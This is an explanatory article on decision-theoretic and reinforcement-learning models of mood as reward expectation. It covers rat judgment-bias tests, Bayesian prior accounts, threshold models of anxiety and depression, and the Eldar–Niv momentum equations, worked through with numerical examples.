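# Decision-theoretic and reinforcement-learning models of mood as reward expectation

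## Mood, valence and prediction error

Reward-expectation models of mood are mathematical accounts of why people, and perhaps other animals, have good and bad moods. They start from the everyday observation that a run of good luck leaves a person cheerful, a run of bad luck leaves them low, and the resulting mood affects how they respond to what happens next. The models represent mood as a number that rises with rewards and falls with disappointments, and that in turn affects what the person or animal expects, chooses or learns. Two groups of researchers built such models, mostly separately, and they differ over what the number measures. One group applied decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, to animal welfare. The other applied reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, to human happiness and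 mood disorders.

### Mood, emotion, valence and arousal

An emotion is short and is about something, such as the fear of a dog that has just growled, while a mood lasts longer and is about nothing in particular. Mendl and Paul (2020) make this distinction in *Animal affect and decision-making* and describe moods as "free-floating". In *The Evolutionary Origins of Mood*, Nettle and Bateson (2012) say an emotion becomes a mood when it carries over into later activities unrelated to its cause, as when a severe fright turns into an anxious mood. An animal that meets one threat after another gradually develops a more anxious baseline, to which it returns even when no threat is near.

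Researchers have not agreed on how long a state must last to count as a mood. Raoult, Moser and Gygax (2017), in *Mood As Cumulative Expectation Mismatch*, describe moods as lasting days or weeks. But much of the evidence from people comes from gambling games in which players repeatedly rate their happiness, and those ratings shift within minutes. A rating that follows the last few gambles does not clearly fit the definition of either a mood or a brief emotion. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, list the relation between lasting moods and brief emotions as an open question.

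Valence is whether a state is positive or negative, and arousal is how activated the person or animal is. The two vary separately. Excitement and anxiety are both high in arousal, but excitement is pleasant and anxiety is unpleasant. Contentment and dejection are both low in arousal and differ in the same way. In practice, arousal is often easier to observe than valence. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* (Paul and Mendl, 2025), a review of animal research, reports that the rate and pitch of calls track arousal fairly reliably in humans and other mammals, whereas valence is harder to hear.

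Most reward-expectation models represent mood as a single number, its valence, so they cannot distinguish a sad animal from a frightened one. Nettle and Bateson use two thresholds instead. They define depressed mood as a high threshold for responding to signs of possible reward, and anxious mood as a low threshold for responding to signs of possible punishment. An individual can be in both moods at once.

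None of these definitions requires that an animal feel anything. Mendl and Paul define a reward as anything an animal will work to get and a punisher as anything it will work to escape or avoid. They call states in animals "mood-like" to leave open whether the animals consciously feel them. With these definitions, researchers can tell from behavior alone which events should improve or worsen an animal's state.

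### Expected value, prediction error and running average

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a trough gives a rat ten drops of sugar water on 70 percent of its visits and nothing on the rest. The expected value of a visit is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 drops, an amount the rat never receives on any single visit.

A reward prediction error is the reward received minus the reward expected. If a rat expects seven drops and gets ten, the error is +3. If it finds the trough empty, the error is −7. A pleasant outcome can still produce a negative error, as five drops would here. Researchers who study people apply the same subtraction to money. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*, a 2026 paper on depression and anxiety, defines the error as the amount a player obtains minus the expected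 value of the chosen gamble.

Mood researchers took the concept of prediction error from the study of learning. In *A primer on the use of computational modelling to investigate affective states*, Neville, Mendl and colleagues (2023) explain the connection with a rat that visits a trough whenever a light comes on and finds a varying amount of sucrose solution there. After each visit, the rat's estimate of what the trough is worth moves by a fraction of the prediction error, and this fraction is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.2, a rat that expected seven drops and got ten would expect 7.6 the next time. A high learning rate helps when the amounts rise and fall in a regular way, but it makes the estimate follow random variation when they scatter around a fixed average.

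A running average gives each past event less weight as newer events arrive. If the average starts at zero and has a rate of one half, each new error moves it halfway from its current value to that error. Suppose the rat always expects seven drops, and its errors on three visits are +3, −7 and +3. The average goes to 1.5, then to −2.75, then to 0.125. If the empty trough comes first, so that the errors are −7, +3 and +3, the average ends at 1.375. An ordinary average would be −0.33 in either order, because it weights all three errors equally.

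The same calculation can be applied to rewards or to prediction errors. With rewards as the input, it estimates how rich the environment has recently been, while with prediction errors it shows whether recent rewards have been better or worse than expected. Much of the disagreement between the two groups of researchers is about which input to use.

### A mood test for rats

Rats cannot rate their mood on a scale as people can, so animal researchers turned to a known tendency in people. Those who are anxious or depressed are more likely than others to interpret an ambiguous event negatively. In 2004 Emma Harding, Elizabeth Paul and Michael Mendl, at the University of Bristol's veterinary school, looked for the same tendency in rats. Their procedure became the model for the judgment-bias test.

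Harding and colleagues trained rats to respond to two tones. When one tone sounded, pressing a lever delivered a food pellet. When the other sounded, the rat had to leave the lever alone to avoid 30 seconds of unpleasant white noise. Training continued until each rat responded correctly to both tones more than half the time on three consecutive days. Some rats then stayed in the same housing conditions, while the others were exposed to small disturbances at random times, up to two a day, such as a tilted cage, damp bedding or a strange rat. Earlier work had linked this kind of housing to a mild depression-like state.

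After nine days, while training continued, the rats began to hear new tones pitched between the two they had learned. Neither food nor noise followed these tones, whatever the rat did. Researchers use the labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" only to describe how a rat behaves when it hears an in-between tone. Pressing the lever, as if the tone signaled food, is an optimistic choice, and holding back, as if noise were coming, is a pessimistic one.

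The rats from the unpredictable cages were slower to press at the food tone and at the in-between tones nearest to it. They also seemed to press less often, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The two groups ate freely available food at the same speed, drank similar amounts of sugar water and were about equally active, which counts against the disturbed rats being just less hungry or more sluggish. The experiment was very small, with nine rats judging by the degrees of freedom in its statistics. The disturbed rats seemed to expect food less, but there was no sign that they expected noise more. Harding and colleagues suspected a floor effect, in which rats already press so rarely near the noise tone that there is little room for a further drop.

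In *Rats may be pessimistic too*, the University of Bristol's announcement of the study, Mendl cautioned that nobody can know for certain what emotions other animals experience. But Harding suggested that a disrupted home life had disrupted the rats' mood.

The design's inventors recognized a weakness in it. A rat that does not press may be expecting noise, but it may also be distracted or slow to act for some other reason. Later versions require the animal to act whether it expects a good or a bad outcome. Mendl and Paul describe one in which the rat presses the right lever at one tone to get a reward and the left lever at another to avoid a punishment. By 2020, they report, researchers had published more than 100 studies using variants of the test on many species. Most showed the predicted effect, but some showed no effect and some showed the opposite.

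Neville and colleagues offer one explanation for the mixed results. An animal's choice at an ambiguous tone depends on how likely it thinks food is, and also on how much it wants the food and dislikes the punishment. Hardship could make a rat think food is less likely but also value it more. These changes would push its choices in opposite directions, so the experimenter might see no effect.

### How good the world is, or how it compares with expectation

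Mendl and Paul's own explanation of such results is that mood works as a prior, the probability an animal gives to some state of the world before it takes the present cue into account. In their example, a rat hears a rustle in the grass that could come from prey or a predator, so it relies on its recent experience. If it has met many predators and found little to eat, its mood-like state reflects that experience, and it treats the rustle as danger. Mood would have much less influence if the cue were an obvious snake.

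Using past experience to set expectations in this way makes sense only if conditions tend to persist from one day to the next. Nettle and Bateson argue that they usually do, for two reasons. First, food and predators do not come and go at random. Second, an animal that is lame or starved today will probably still be so tomorrow, and will fare worse whatever it tries.

The rival idea is that mood accumulates prediction errors. Eldar and colleagues hold that happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, and much less on the total a person has won. *The pursuit of happiness*, a 2022 paper on reinforcement learning, describes mood in such models as a moving average of reward prediction errors, which indicates whether an environment is getting better or worse. Eldar and colleagues give the example of an animal foraging among fruit trees in a season of good weather. Each tree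 it visits holds more fruit than it expected, so its mood improves. The improved mood reflects that fruit is becoming more plentiful everywhere, which no single tree could reveal, and it lets the animal raise its expectations of the remaining trees faster.

The two ideas make different predictions once expectations have had time to settle. Imagine one rat that has found ten drops of sugar water at every visit for months, and another that long found two drops but this morning found four. If mood is a prior about reward, the first rat should be in the better mood because its environment is richer. If mood is an accumulation of prediction errors, the first rat's mood should be neutral because it gets the ten drops it expects. The second rat has just had an error of +2, so it should be in the better mood until it gets used to four drops and the errors shrink to zero. If the first rat's supply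 then fell to eight drops, the prediction-error account implies that it would be in a bad mood while still drinking twice as much as the second rat.

In many ordinary situations the two accounts predict the same thing, since an unexpected reward raises both the estimate of how good the world is and the tally of prediction errors. For example, damp bedding and tilted cages made the world of Harding's rats worse, and also worse than their weeks of training had led them to expect, so their slower pressing fits either account. To tell the accounts apart, an experimenter has to vary how good things are independently of how good the subject expects them to be, which is much easier with people playing gambles on a screen than with caged rats.

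### Two literatures

In animal-welfare science, the idea of mood as a prior grew out of the judgment-bias test. Mendl and colleagues proposed in 2010 that long-lasting mood-like states guide decisions when cues are ambiguous. Two years later, the behavioral ecologists Nettle and Bateson asked why natural selection would have favored such a mechanism over emotions that reset after each event. Computational neuroscientists started from evidence that dopamine neurons signal reward prediction errors. In 2014 Robb Rutledge and colleagues used such errors to account for the happiness ratings that people gave during a gambling task, and in 2015 Eran Eldar and Yael Niv tested how mood alters the response to later rewards. In 2016 Eldar and colleagues combined the two lines of work into one theory.

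Soon afterward, Raoult and colleagues tested the neuroscientists' theory on the animal researchers' data. They collected 95 judgment-bias studies, containing 162 tests, and scored whether each attempt to alter mood had given the subjects something better or worse than they had reason to expect. The scores were poor predictors of whether a test came out as its experimenters had predicted. Surprises during the testing itself seemed to matter more and could even reverse the result.

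This is weak evidence against the prediction-error account. Hardly any of the original experimenters had tried to create a mismatch with expectation, so Raoult and colleagues had to infer one from descriptions of housing and handling. Only 18 of the 162 tests had no inferred mismatch, which left few to compare the others with. The changes they scored as worse than expected, such as less space or rougher handling, would also make an animal's prior more pessimistic.

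Three years later, Mendl and Paul still found no study that had systematically varied the order and timing of rewards and punishments to test whether an animal's mood depends more on their absolute level or on how they compare with what the animal expected. In 2025, Paul and Mendl described research on this question in animals as still at an early stage.

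## Mood as a prior expectation of reward and threat

If mood is a prior, we can use decision theory to calculate how much it should shift an animal's choices and when it should have little effect. The calculation depends only on the prior, the evidence from the cue, and the sizes of the possible gain and loss.

### The choice rule

Suppose a rat hears a tone and can either press a lever or leave it alone. Leaving it alone is safe and worth 0. Pressing brings a gain R if the world is in a good state, in which the lever delivers food, and a loss L if it is in a bad state, in which the lever sets off unpleasant noise. If the rat gives the good state a probability q, the expected value of pressing is qR − (1 − q)L. That value is above 0 when

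q > L/(R + L)

If the gain and the loss are equal, the rat should press whenever q, the probability of the good state, is above 0.5. If the loss is three times the gain, it should press only when q is above 0.75.

The rat arrives at q by combining its prior with the tone. Call the prior probability of the good state π. The evidence in the tone is a likelihood ratio: how many times likelier the rat is to hear this sound in the good state than in the bad one. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds after the tone are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

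q/(1 − q) = [π/(1 − π)] × likelihood ratio

If R and L are both 10, the rat should press when q is above 0.5. Suppose the tone is only 1.2 times as likely in the good state as in the bad one. A rat in a low mood, with a prior of 0.4, starts with odds of 0.67. The tone raises them to 0.8, a probability of 0.44, so the rat does not press. A rat in a better mood, with a prior of 0.6, starts with odds of 1.5. The tone raises them to 1.8, a probability of 0.64, so this rat presses. If the tone were instead 20 times as likely in the good state, the two probabilities would be 0.93 and 0.97, and both rats would press.

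The same rule gives a cut-off on the pitch of the tone. Suppose the rat's hearing is noisy, so that the pitch it hears varies around the true pitch in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The food tone and the noise tone are a distance d apart, and x is the pitch the rat hears, measured from the midpoint toward the food tone. For two bell curves of equal width, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is xd/σ². It is zero at the midpoint and rises steadily toward the food tone. The rat should press when x is above

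(σ²/d) · ln[(1 − π)L/(πR)]

A lower prior moves this cut-off toward the food tone, so a tone must sound more like the food tone before the rat presses. The cut-off moves farther when σ²/d is large, which happens when the tones are hard to tell apart.

If the two tones are four standard deviations apart and the stakes are equal, priors of 0.4 and 0.6 for the food tone put the cut-off a tenth of a standard deviation to either side of the midpoint. The gloomier rat would then press on 46 percent of trials at the midpoint tone and the more cheerful one on 54 percent. At the food tone, they would press on 97 and 98 percent. This is why the judgment-bias test relies on in-between tones. It also suggests why results are often unclear, since even the eight-point gap at the midpoint is hard to detect in a handful of rats. Doubling the noise in the rats' hearing would widen that gap, with the rats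 pressing on 42 and 58 percent of trials.

### Beliefs and stakes

The expression inside the logarithm is the product of (1 − π)/π, the odds the rat gives to the bad state before it hears a tone, and L/R, how much it stands to lose relative to what it could gain. Only this product affects the cut-off. It is 1.5 for the rat with a prior of 0.4 and equal stakes, and also for a rat that gives the good state a probability of 0.6 but dislikes the noise 2.25 times as much as it likes the food. These two rats would press at exactly the same tones, although only the first is pessimistic about what will happen. As long as the food and the noise stay the same, the experimenter can't tell the two rats apart, however many trials they run. Some later experiments therefore vary the stakes.

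A change in the stakes can also look like a change in mood. If the noise is quieter, so that L is 7 instead of 10, the probability the rat needs in order to press falls to 7/17, or about 0.41. The rat that held back at a probability of 0.44 now presses. An observer who saw only its choices might conclude that it had become more optimistic, but its prior is still 0.4.

Changes in the prior and in the value of food can also cancel out. If hardship lowers a rat's prior probability of reward from 0.5 to 0.4 but makes food worth 1.5 times as much to it, the product of the prior odds and the relative value of food stays at 1 and the cut-off does not move. Mendl and Paul suggest that hunger and a negative mood may offset each other in this way, which could explain some of the null and opposite results in judgment-bias tests.

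The same ambiguity applies to low mood in people. In *An evolutionary model of low mood states*, Nettle (2008) describes three common symptoms as different ways of discouraging risky action. Anhedonia, the loss of pleasure, makes the possible payoff seem too small, pessimism makes success seem too unlikely, and fatigue makes the effort seem too great. In the choice rule, anhedonia lowers R, pessimism lowers π, and fatigue adds a cost to pressing. Any of the three would make a person do less, but only pessimism changes the prior.

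Nettle and Bateson apply the same rule to detecting danger. They take from signal detection theory a formula for how strong the evidence of a threat, measured as a likelihood ratio, must be before an animal should react. It multiplies the prior odds against the threat by the loss from a false alarm relative to the loss from a miss. Suppose that a predator causes 2 percent of the rustles an animal hears, and that the animal loses 1 unit of energy by running from nothing and the equivalent of 200 by ignoring a predator. The required likelihood ratio is then 49 × 1/200, or about 0.245. A rustle of a kind four times as common among harmless rustles as among those a predator makes has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, just enough for the animal to run. Given the prior of 2 percent, the chance of a predator is then only about half a percent, so nearly all of the animal's flights will be false alarms.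 Researchers call this the smoke detector principle, because a smoke detector that often goes off for burnt toast is better than one that misses a fire.

An animal that ran from 200 rustles to escape one predator would look pessimistic, but its beliefs could be accurate. Houston, Trimmer and colleagues argue in *Is optimism optimal?* that much talk of optimistic and pessimistic animals is misleading for this reason, and that some apparent biases arise because researchers have misidentified the payoffs the animal should be maximizing. Nettle and Bateson similarly object to the term "cognitive bias", a common name for the effect that judgment-bias tests measure, because an in-between tone has no correct answer for the animal to get wrong.

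### Expecting less reward or more threat

The choice rule has only two states of the world, food and noise, so a rat that expects food less must expect noise more. Outside the laboratory, most rustles in the grass signal neither food nor danger, so an animal can expect little food without expecting many predators. Theories of mood in animals have separated the two expectations from the start.

In 2010, Mendl, Oliver Burman and Paul proposed that the brain has one system for acquiring rewards and another for avoiding punishment, each of which can be more or less active. Mendl and Paul kept this scheme in 2020 and described four states. Frequent rewards produce an excited, positive state, and missing out on rewards produces a low-energy, negative one that resembles depression. Frequent punishment produces a high-energy, negative state that resembles anxiety, and avoiding punishment produces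 calm. An animal's mood-like state is the accumulated effect of many such episodes, with older ones probably counting for less. Nettle and Bateson's two thresholds divide moods in much the same way.

The distinction matters for behavior, for example when an animal hears a rustle and can approach, ignore it or flee. Approaching has a payoff of 10 if the source is food and −20 if it is a predator. Ignoring a predator has a payoff of −5, and fleeing has a payoff of −1 whatever made the noise. All other payoffs are 0. The table gives the expected value of each action for animals with different expectations.

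| Mood | Chance of food | Chance of predator | Approach | Ignore | Flee | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.3 | 0.1 | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Approach |
| Depressed | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | Ignore |
| Anxious | 0.3 | 0.3 | −3.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | Flee |
| Depressed and anxious | 0.1 | 0.3 | −5.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 | Flee |

The depressed animal stays where it is because it has too little to gain from moving. The anxious animal runs, although it expects food as often as the neutral one. A test that records only whether an animal approaches would score both as pessimistic. Harding's rats, which were slow to press for food, looked more like the depressed animal, but the suspected floor effect could have hidden signs of anxiety.

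Nettle and Bateson point out that loss and humiliation typically trigger depression in people, while danger typically triggers anxiety. But many people have both at once, which is puzzling if the two thresholds are independent. Nettle and Bateson suggest that poor physical condition explains the overlap. A weak or injured animal copes badly with a predator it failed to notice, so it should be more easily alarmed. It also has little energy to spare for a failed hunt, so it should be harder to tempt into hunting. Consistent with the first prediction, starlings without water to bathe in react more strongly to another starling's alarm call, presumably because their flight feathers are in worse condition and they are less able to escape.

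It is less clear whether bad experiences with threat should lower expectations of reward, or whether trouble in one part of life should affect the rest. Nettle and Bateson mention birds whose willingness to eat possibly toxic prey changed when researchers gave them cover in their cages. Cover should make predators seem less dangerous, but it gives a bird no information about toxins. If mood were only a set of learned probabilities, animals should have a separate mood for each kind of hazard. Nettle and Bateson tentatively explain the overlap, again, by physical condition, which affects how well an animal copes with any setback.

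Mendl and Paul note that most judgment-bias tests use food as the reward, while the treatments meant to alter mood range from social isolation to changes in temperature. Many of these treatments still have the predicted effect, which suggests that animals pool experience across different parts of life. But punishing treatments make animals pessimistic in some tests that use only food and not in others. Resolving this inconsistency would require experiments that vary reward and punishment separately and then test for expectations of each, but Mendl and Paul knew of none.

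They also suggest how a mood could come to act as a prior without the animal calculating probabilities. A rat that hears a rustle most readily recalls earlier rustles it heard in a similar state. After a dangerous period, most of these will be rustles that came before an attack, so running away will seem the best choice. People show a comparable effect, called mood-dependent memory, in which they more easily remember things they learned in the same mood. If the rat plans ahead by imagining what each action would lead to, its mood might influence that stage too.

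### When past experience is worth carrying forward

How much one reward should raise an animal's expectation of the next depends on how persistent conditions are. In a simple example, the world is either good, with a reward on 70 percent of occasions, or bad, with a reward on 30 percent. After each occasion it stays as it is with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. An animal that initially considers the two states equally likely expects a reward with probability 0.5. If it gets one, the probability that the world was good on that occasion rises to 0.7. Because the world may have switched since, the probability that it is good now is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The chance of a reward next time is therefore 0.66 × 0.7 + 0.34 × 0.3, or about 0.56.

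If the world had only a 0.5 probability of staying the same, the first reward would not affect the chance of a second, which would remain 0.50. In a world that switches nine times out of ten, one reward even lowers the chance of another to 0.44. Mendl and Paul illustrate such a reversal with the seasons. The longer winter has lasted, the more likely it is that spring will come soon.

A second reward in the more persistent world raises the chance to 0.60, and a third raises it to 0.62. Further rewards never raise it above about 0.64, because the world may have just turned bad at any point. If the animal then observes nothing, its optimism should fade by about half every three occasions. Like a mood, an optimal prior therefore builds up over several events, levels off, and fades when nothing happens.

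Nettle and Bateson conclude that mood is most useful when conditions persist to a moderate degree. If today's conditions don't help predict tomorrow's, an animal has no reason to let them shape its expectations. If conditions never change, it can form its expectations once and keep them for life. When conditions persist for a while but eventually change, it needs expectations that also persist but can still change.

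They also consider the animal's own condition, which a bad day can worsen. In their illustrative model, threats are present half the time on average, and all mistakes and successes matter equally after an average day. The animal should react when the evidence for a threat is at least as strong as the evidence against it, a likelihood ratio of 1. Suppose that yesterday threats were present 90 percent of the time. If half of the excess over the average carries over to today and yesterday barely weakened the animal, the required ratio falls to 0.42. If only a tenth carries over but yesterday left the animal much less able to cope with a threat it fails to notice, the ratio falls to 0.71. The animal is jumpier in the first case mainly because it expects more threats, and in the second mainly because a missed threat would harm it more. Nettle and Bateson call the result mood in both cases, so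 their concept of mood is broader than a prior.

Nettle and Bateson observe that the order of outcomes can also affect mood, so two poor outcomes followed by a good one can have a different effect from a good one followed by two poor ones. They suggest that animals may be sensitive to whether things are improving or getting worse, an idea central to the momentum model. But a prior can produce an order effect without tracking the direction of change, because later outcomes are better evidence about the present. In the world that persists with probability 0.9, the chance of another reward is 0.48 after two misses and then a reward, but 0.43 after a reward and then two misses. An experiment that found only that mood depends on order could not distinguish the two accounts.

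When an animal has no reliable way to learn how dangerous its surroundings are, its expectation has to come from natural selection. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *It is optimal to be optimistic about survival*, show that such an animal should act as if its risk of death were lower than the average for its species. Suppose, for example, that half of the places where a species lives carry a 10 percent risk of death each year and the other half carry a 50 percent risk, for an average of 30 percent. An animal can expect to live ten years in a safe place and two in a dangerous one. The average is six years, which is what a uniform risk of about 17 percent would give. Most of the future years worth planning for are in the safe places, so plans should suit those places more than the dangerous ones. An animal could therefore look optimistic even if nothing had ever happened to put it in a good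 mood.

### Mood as readiness to approach or flee

In the choice rule, the animal decides after hearing one cue. In the wild it can usually wait for more evidence, but waiting gives prey time to escape and a predator time to attack. Trimmer, Paul and colleagues (2013) modelled this problem in *On the Evolution and Optimality of Mood States*. An unfamiliar animal appears, which is a predator with probability p and otherwise prey. The decision-maker keeps a running total of the evidence, and approaches if the total reaches an upper threshold or flees if it reaches a lower one. Psychologists call this a drift-diffusion model, and it describes people's reaction times well in simple two-option choices.

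The payoffs depend on V, the value of the animal's life, measured by how successfully it is likely to reproduce in future.

| | Approach | Avoid |
|---|---|---|
| The newcomer is prey | V plus the value of the catch, which shrinks with delay | V |
| The newcomer is a predator | 0, because the animal dies | V times the chance of escape, which shrinks with delay |

Trimmer and colleagues calculated the thresholds that give the highest expected payoff. As predators become more common, the threshold for fleeing falls, so the animal needs less evidence to flee. Above a certain probability of predators, the threshold is zero and the animal flees at once from anything that appears. It approaches at once when predators are rare enough, and between these extremes it does best to wait and look. That middle range is wider when predators and prey are slow, because a short delay then does little harm.

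Trimmer and colleagues then treated the two thresholds as a mood. They interpreted a close approach threshold as a strong tendency to seek reward, and a close avoidance threshold as a strong tendency to avoid punishment. Rotating these two axes by 45 degrees turns them into valence and arousal. A high risk of predators produces negative valence and high arousal, which looks like anxiety. The two thresholds summarize everything that matters for the decision: how common predators are, how fast predators and prey move, how large the prey is, and how much the animal's life is worth. An animal could remember the thresholds from one encounter to the next instead of keeping track of each fact separately.

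The model shows that a two-dimensional mood could guide such decisions as well as possible, but it is not evidence that moods evolved this way. The thresholds were calculated to be optimal, and valence and arousal are the same thresholds in another form, so they must be optimal too. Trimmer and colleagues leave open whether the resemblance to the moods people feel is only superficial. They also model just one choice between two actions, and suggest that distinguishing fear from anger, for example, might take at least one more dimension.

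### When poor condition favors risk

In Trimmer and colleagues' model, lowering the value of the animal's life made its mood more positive, which they acknowledge may seem counterintuitive. The choice rule explains this result. If escape is certain and time does not matter, avoiding the newcomer is safe. Approaching gains the value of the catch if the newcomer is prey and loses V, the value of the animal's life, if it is a predator. A healthy animal whose life is worth 20 catches should therefore approach only if the chance of prey is above 20/21, or 95 percent. For a starving animal whose life is worth only five catches, the threshold is 5/6, or 83 percent. If the chance is 90 percent, the starving animal should approach and the healthy one should not, even though both have the same estimate of the odds.

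Nettle and Bateson expect poor condition to have the opposite effect and make an animal both more anxious and more depressed. The disagreement comes from different assumptions about how weakness changes the payoffs. In the model of Trimmer and colleagues, approaching a predator is always fatal, so a weak animal fares no worse than a strong one and has less to lose. Nettle and Bateson assume that mistakes harm a weak animal more. Either could be right, depending on the kind of weakness. Caution makes sense for a lame bird but does little for one that will die tonight unless it eats.

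Mendl and Paul treat hunger as separate from mood. Low blood sugar makes food more valuable to a rat, while a history of attacks makes danger seem more likely. When hunger and mood favor different responses to an ambiguous rustle, Mendl and Paul expect a long-standing mood to have more influence, because blood sugar changes from hour to hour and is less consistently linked with how past rustles turned out. If the rat's mood has changed only recently, hunger should count for more. On this view, a starving rat that still expects trouble approaches because it needs the food, not because it is in a good mood.

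This division fits the idea of mood as a prior better than the alternative, in which an animal close to death can count as cheerful. But it means that approaching an ambiguous cue is an unreliable sign of a good mood, at least in animals that may be hungry. Carranza-Pinedo, in *Rethinking Core Affect*, more broadly criticizes the standard assumption that positive states go with approach and negative states with avoidance. Anger doesn't fit that assumption well, since it is usually unpleasant but often makes people and animals move toward its target.

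Nettle's 2008 model gives a fuller account of when an individual in a bad situation should be cautious and when it should take risks. He represents the individual's circumstances, such as health, food or social standing, as a single number that is dangerous below a certain threshold. At each step the individual loses a fixed amount to upkeep and chooses an action. All the actions have the same average payoff, but the payoffs of riskier actions vary more. The individual first aims to avoid ending up below the threshold. If the chance of that is 1 percent or less, it aims for the largest possible gain.

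In Nettle's illustration, the danger line is at 6, upkeep subtracts 1, and each action adds 3 on average, with a standard deviation anywhere from 1 to 10. An individual at 5 can expect to reach 7, just above the line. The safest action gives it an 84 percent chance of ending above the line and the riskiest only 54 percent, so it should be cautious. An individual at 3 can expect to reach only 5. The safest action gives it a 16 percent chance of ending above the line and the riskiest 46 percent, so it should gamble. An individual at 20 can take an action with a standard deviation of almost 7 and still have only a 1 percent chance of falling below the line.

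People and animals should therefore take risks when things are going well, avoid them when things are going badly, and take them again when the situation is desperate. The risk-taking in desperate situations follows from the arithmetic and matches earlier models of animals close to starvation. The increase in risk-taking when things are going well depends more on Nettle's assumption that a safe individual will aim for the largest gain, although he notes that a model in which individuals aim to get the resources they need to reproduce gave a similar pattern.

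The individual in Nettle's model always knows the odds of every action, and only its circumstances differ. The model therefore explains why low mood might go with caution even if no one has become more pessimistic about the world. Nettle treats pessimism as one of the ways low mood makes people careful, which leaves open whether the pessimistic expectations are accurate.

There is good evidence that desperate animals take risks. Severely underfed animals become more active and leave cover even when predators are near, and in many species they switch from steady to variable food sources. People who are acutely short of food become restless and impulsive, whereas an account based only on low expectations would predict listlessness.

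The evidence from mood disorders is weaker. Nettle suggests that ordinary depression is a response to circumstances that seem poor, and that agitated depression is a response to circumstances that seem dire. Patients with agitated depression feel wretched but are restless and drawn to risky pleasures. He extends the idea to dysphoric mania, in which the energy and impulsiveness of mania occur with sadness or anxiety. Doctors have reported mania after terrible events, including "funeral mania" after a relative's death. But the best studies, which compared life events before and after manic episodes in the same patients, found no sign that bad events set off the episodes. Nettle replies that those studies did not separate dysphoric from euphoric mania, and that only the dysphoric kind should follow disaster.

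## Mood as a running average of prediction errors

In the momentum model, mood is a running average of recent prediction errors. It also changes how large the next reward seems, and so what the person or animal learns from it. The proposed benefits and disorders of mood both depend on this effect on perception.

### The equations

Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, added mood to the standard learning rule, in which an expectation moves by a fraction of each prediction error. In their version, the learner compares its expectation v with a perceived reward, r × f^m, instead of the actual reward r. Here m is mood, on a scale from −1 to 1, and f is the mood bias. The prediction error is

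δ = r × f^m − v

and it changes both the expectation and the mood:

v ← v + αδ

h ← h + β(δ − h), with m = tanh(h)

The arrow means that the quantity on the right replaces the one on the left. The learning rates α and β set how fast expectation and mood change, and h is the running average of errors. The function tanh leaves small numbers almost unchanged and squeezes large ones toward 1 or −1, which keeps mood within its limits.

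If f is 1, mood has no effect on perception. If f is 1.2, a reward of 10 seems like 12 in the best possible mood and 8.3 in the worst. If f is below 1, the effect reverses, as when a dime seems worthless to someone who has just won the lottery.

Eldar and Niv multiplied the reward by the bias so that mood would change large and small rewards by the same proportion. Oddly, this means a good mood would make a loss of 10 seem like a loss of up to 12. A reward of zero would stay at zero in any mood.

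The 2016 paper by Eldar and colleagues adds the bias instead:

v ← v + α(r + fm − v)

m ← m + β(r − v − m)

In this version, f is the amount that each unit of mood adds to the perceived reward, so f = 0 means no bias. If f is 1 and mood is 2, a loss of 5 is perceived as a loss of 3.

The two versions also differ in which errors mood averages, and this largely determines whether mood is stable. The 2015 version averages perceived errors, which already include the effect of mood, while the 2016 equations average objective errors, r − v. Later researchers mixed features of the two versions. Chang and Chou (2018), in *A Dynamical Bifurcation Model of Bipolar Disorder Based on Learned Expectation*, combined an added bias with perceived errors, while Lavín, García and Fuentes (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, combined a multiplied bias with objective errors.

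The rate β can also separate moods from emotions. At β = 1, only the latest event counts, and Gregorová, Eldar and colleagues (2024) suggest in *A cognitive-computational account of mood swings in adolescence* that "emotion" is then the better word. At a lower rate, many events contribute, so the average describes a mood.

They also discuss an amendment to the model, in which mood follows the change in expectation, αδ, instead of the error itself. A teenager who gets a surprising "like" on social media might attribute it to a new haircut and expect more likes, or to a slip of the finger and expect no more. The surprise is the same size in both cases, but under the amendment only the first should improve mood. The strict form of the amendment seems too strong, since winning or losing a single wheel-of-fortune draw still changed the feelings of Eldar and Niv's participants, even though they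 could learn nothing from it about later games.

### Constant and rising rewards

Without any bias, mood rises after a lasting increase in reward and then falls back toward zero. Suppose a rat that expects nothing starts to find ten drops of sugar water at every visit, and both learning rates are 0.1. The first error is 10, and each later error is 90 percent of the one before. Without the tanh limit, mood rises to 1 after the first visit and 1.8 after the second. It peaks at about 3.9 around the tenth visit, when the rat expects about 6.5 drops. Mood then falls to 1.4 by the thirtieth visit and 0.3 by the fiftieth, although the rat still gets ten drops each time.

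If the reward keeps rising by 0.2 drops a visit, the rat's expectation eventually rises at the same rate. Since the expectation moves by a tenth of the error each visit, the error must then be 2 drops. The expectation stays that far behind the reward, and the rat's mood settles at 2 for as long as the rise continues. A steady fall of 0.2 drops a visit would hold mood at −2.

### How a biased perception can speed up learning

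Mood is useful to an animal only if it does more than record prediction errors. Eldar and colleagues argue that it becomes useful when it biases perception, because sources of reward often change together, like the fruit trees in their example.

Suppose a monkey expects 10 fruits from each of ten trees, but a good season has raised every tree's yield to 14. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no mood bias, one visit raises its expectation of each tree to 10.4. With a bias of 1 in the 2016 equations, its expectation of the first tree still rises to 10.4, because its mood is neutral when it arrives. By the tenth tree, nine good surprises have raised its mood to 2.45. The 14 fruits seem like 16.45, and its expectation rises to about 10.65, a step 60 percent larger than without mood.

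The monkey doesn't have to work out what caused the change or which trees it affected. But a run of luck at unrelated trees would raise its mood just as a good season does. If the tenth tree still had its usual 10 fruits, they would seem like 12.45, and the monkey would come to expect more from a tree that had not changed.

The same mechanism helps when a single source of reward keeps improving, as fruit does when spring arrives. For the rat whose reward rises by 0.2 drops a visit, a bias of 1 halves the lag from 2 drops to 1. The rat's expectation now moves by a tenth of the sum of the error and the mood. Since mood equals the average error, an error of 1 and a mood of 1 produce the required rise of 0.2. With a bias of f, the lag is 2/(1 + f).

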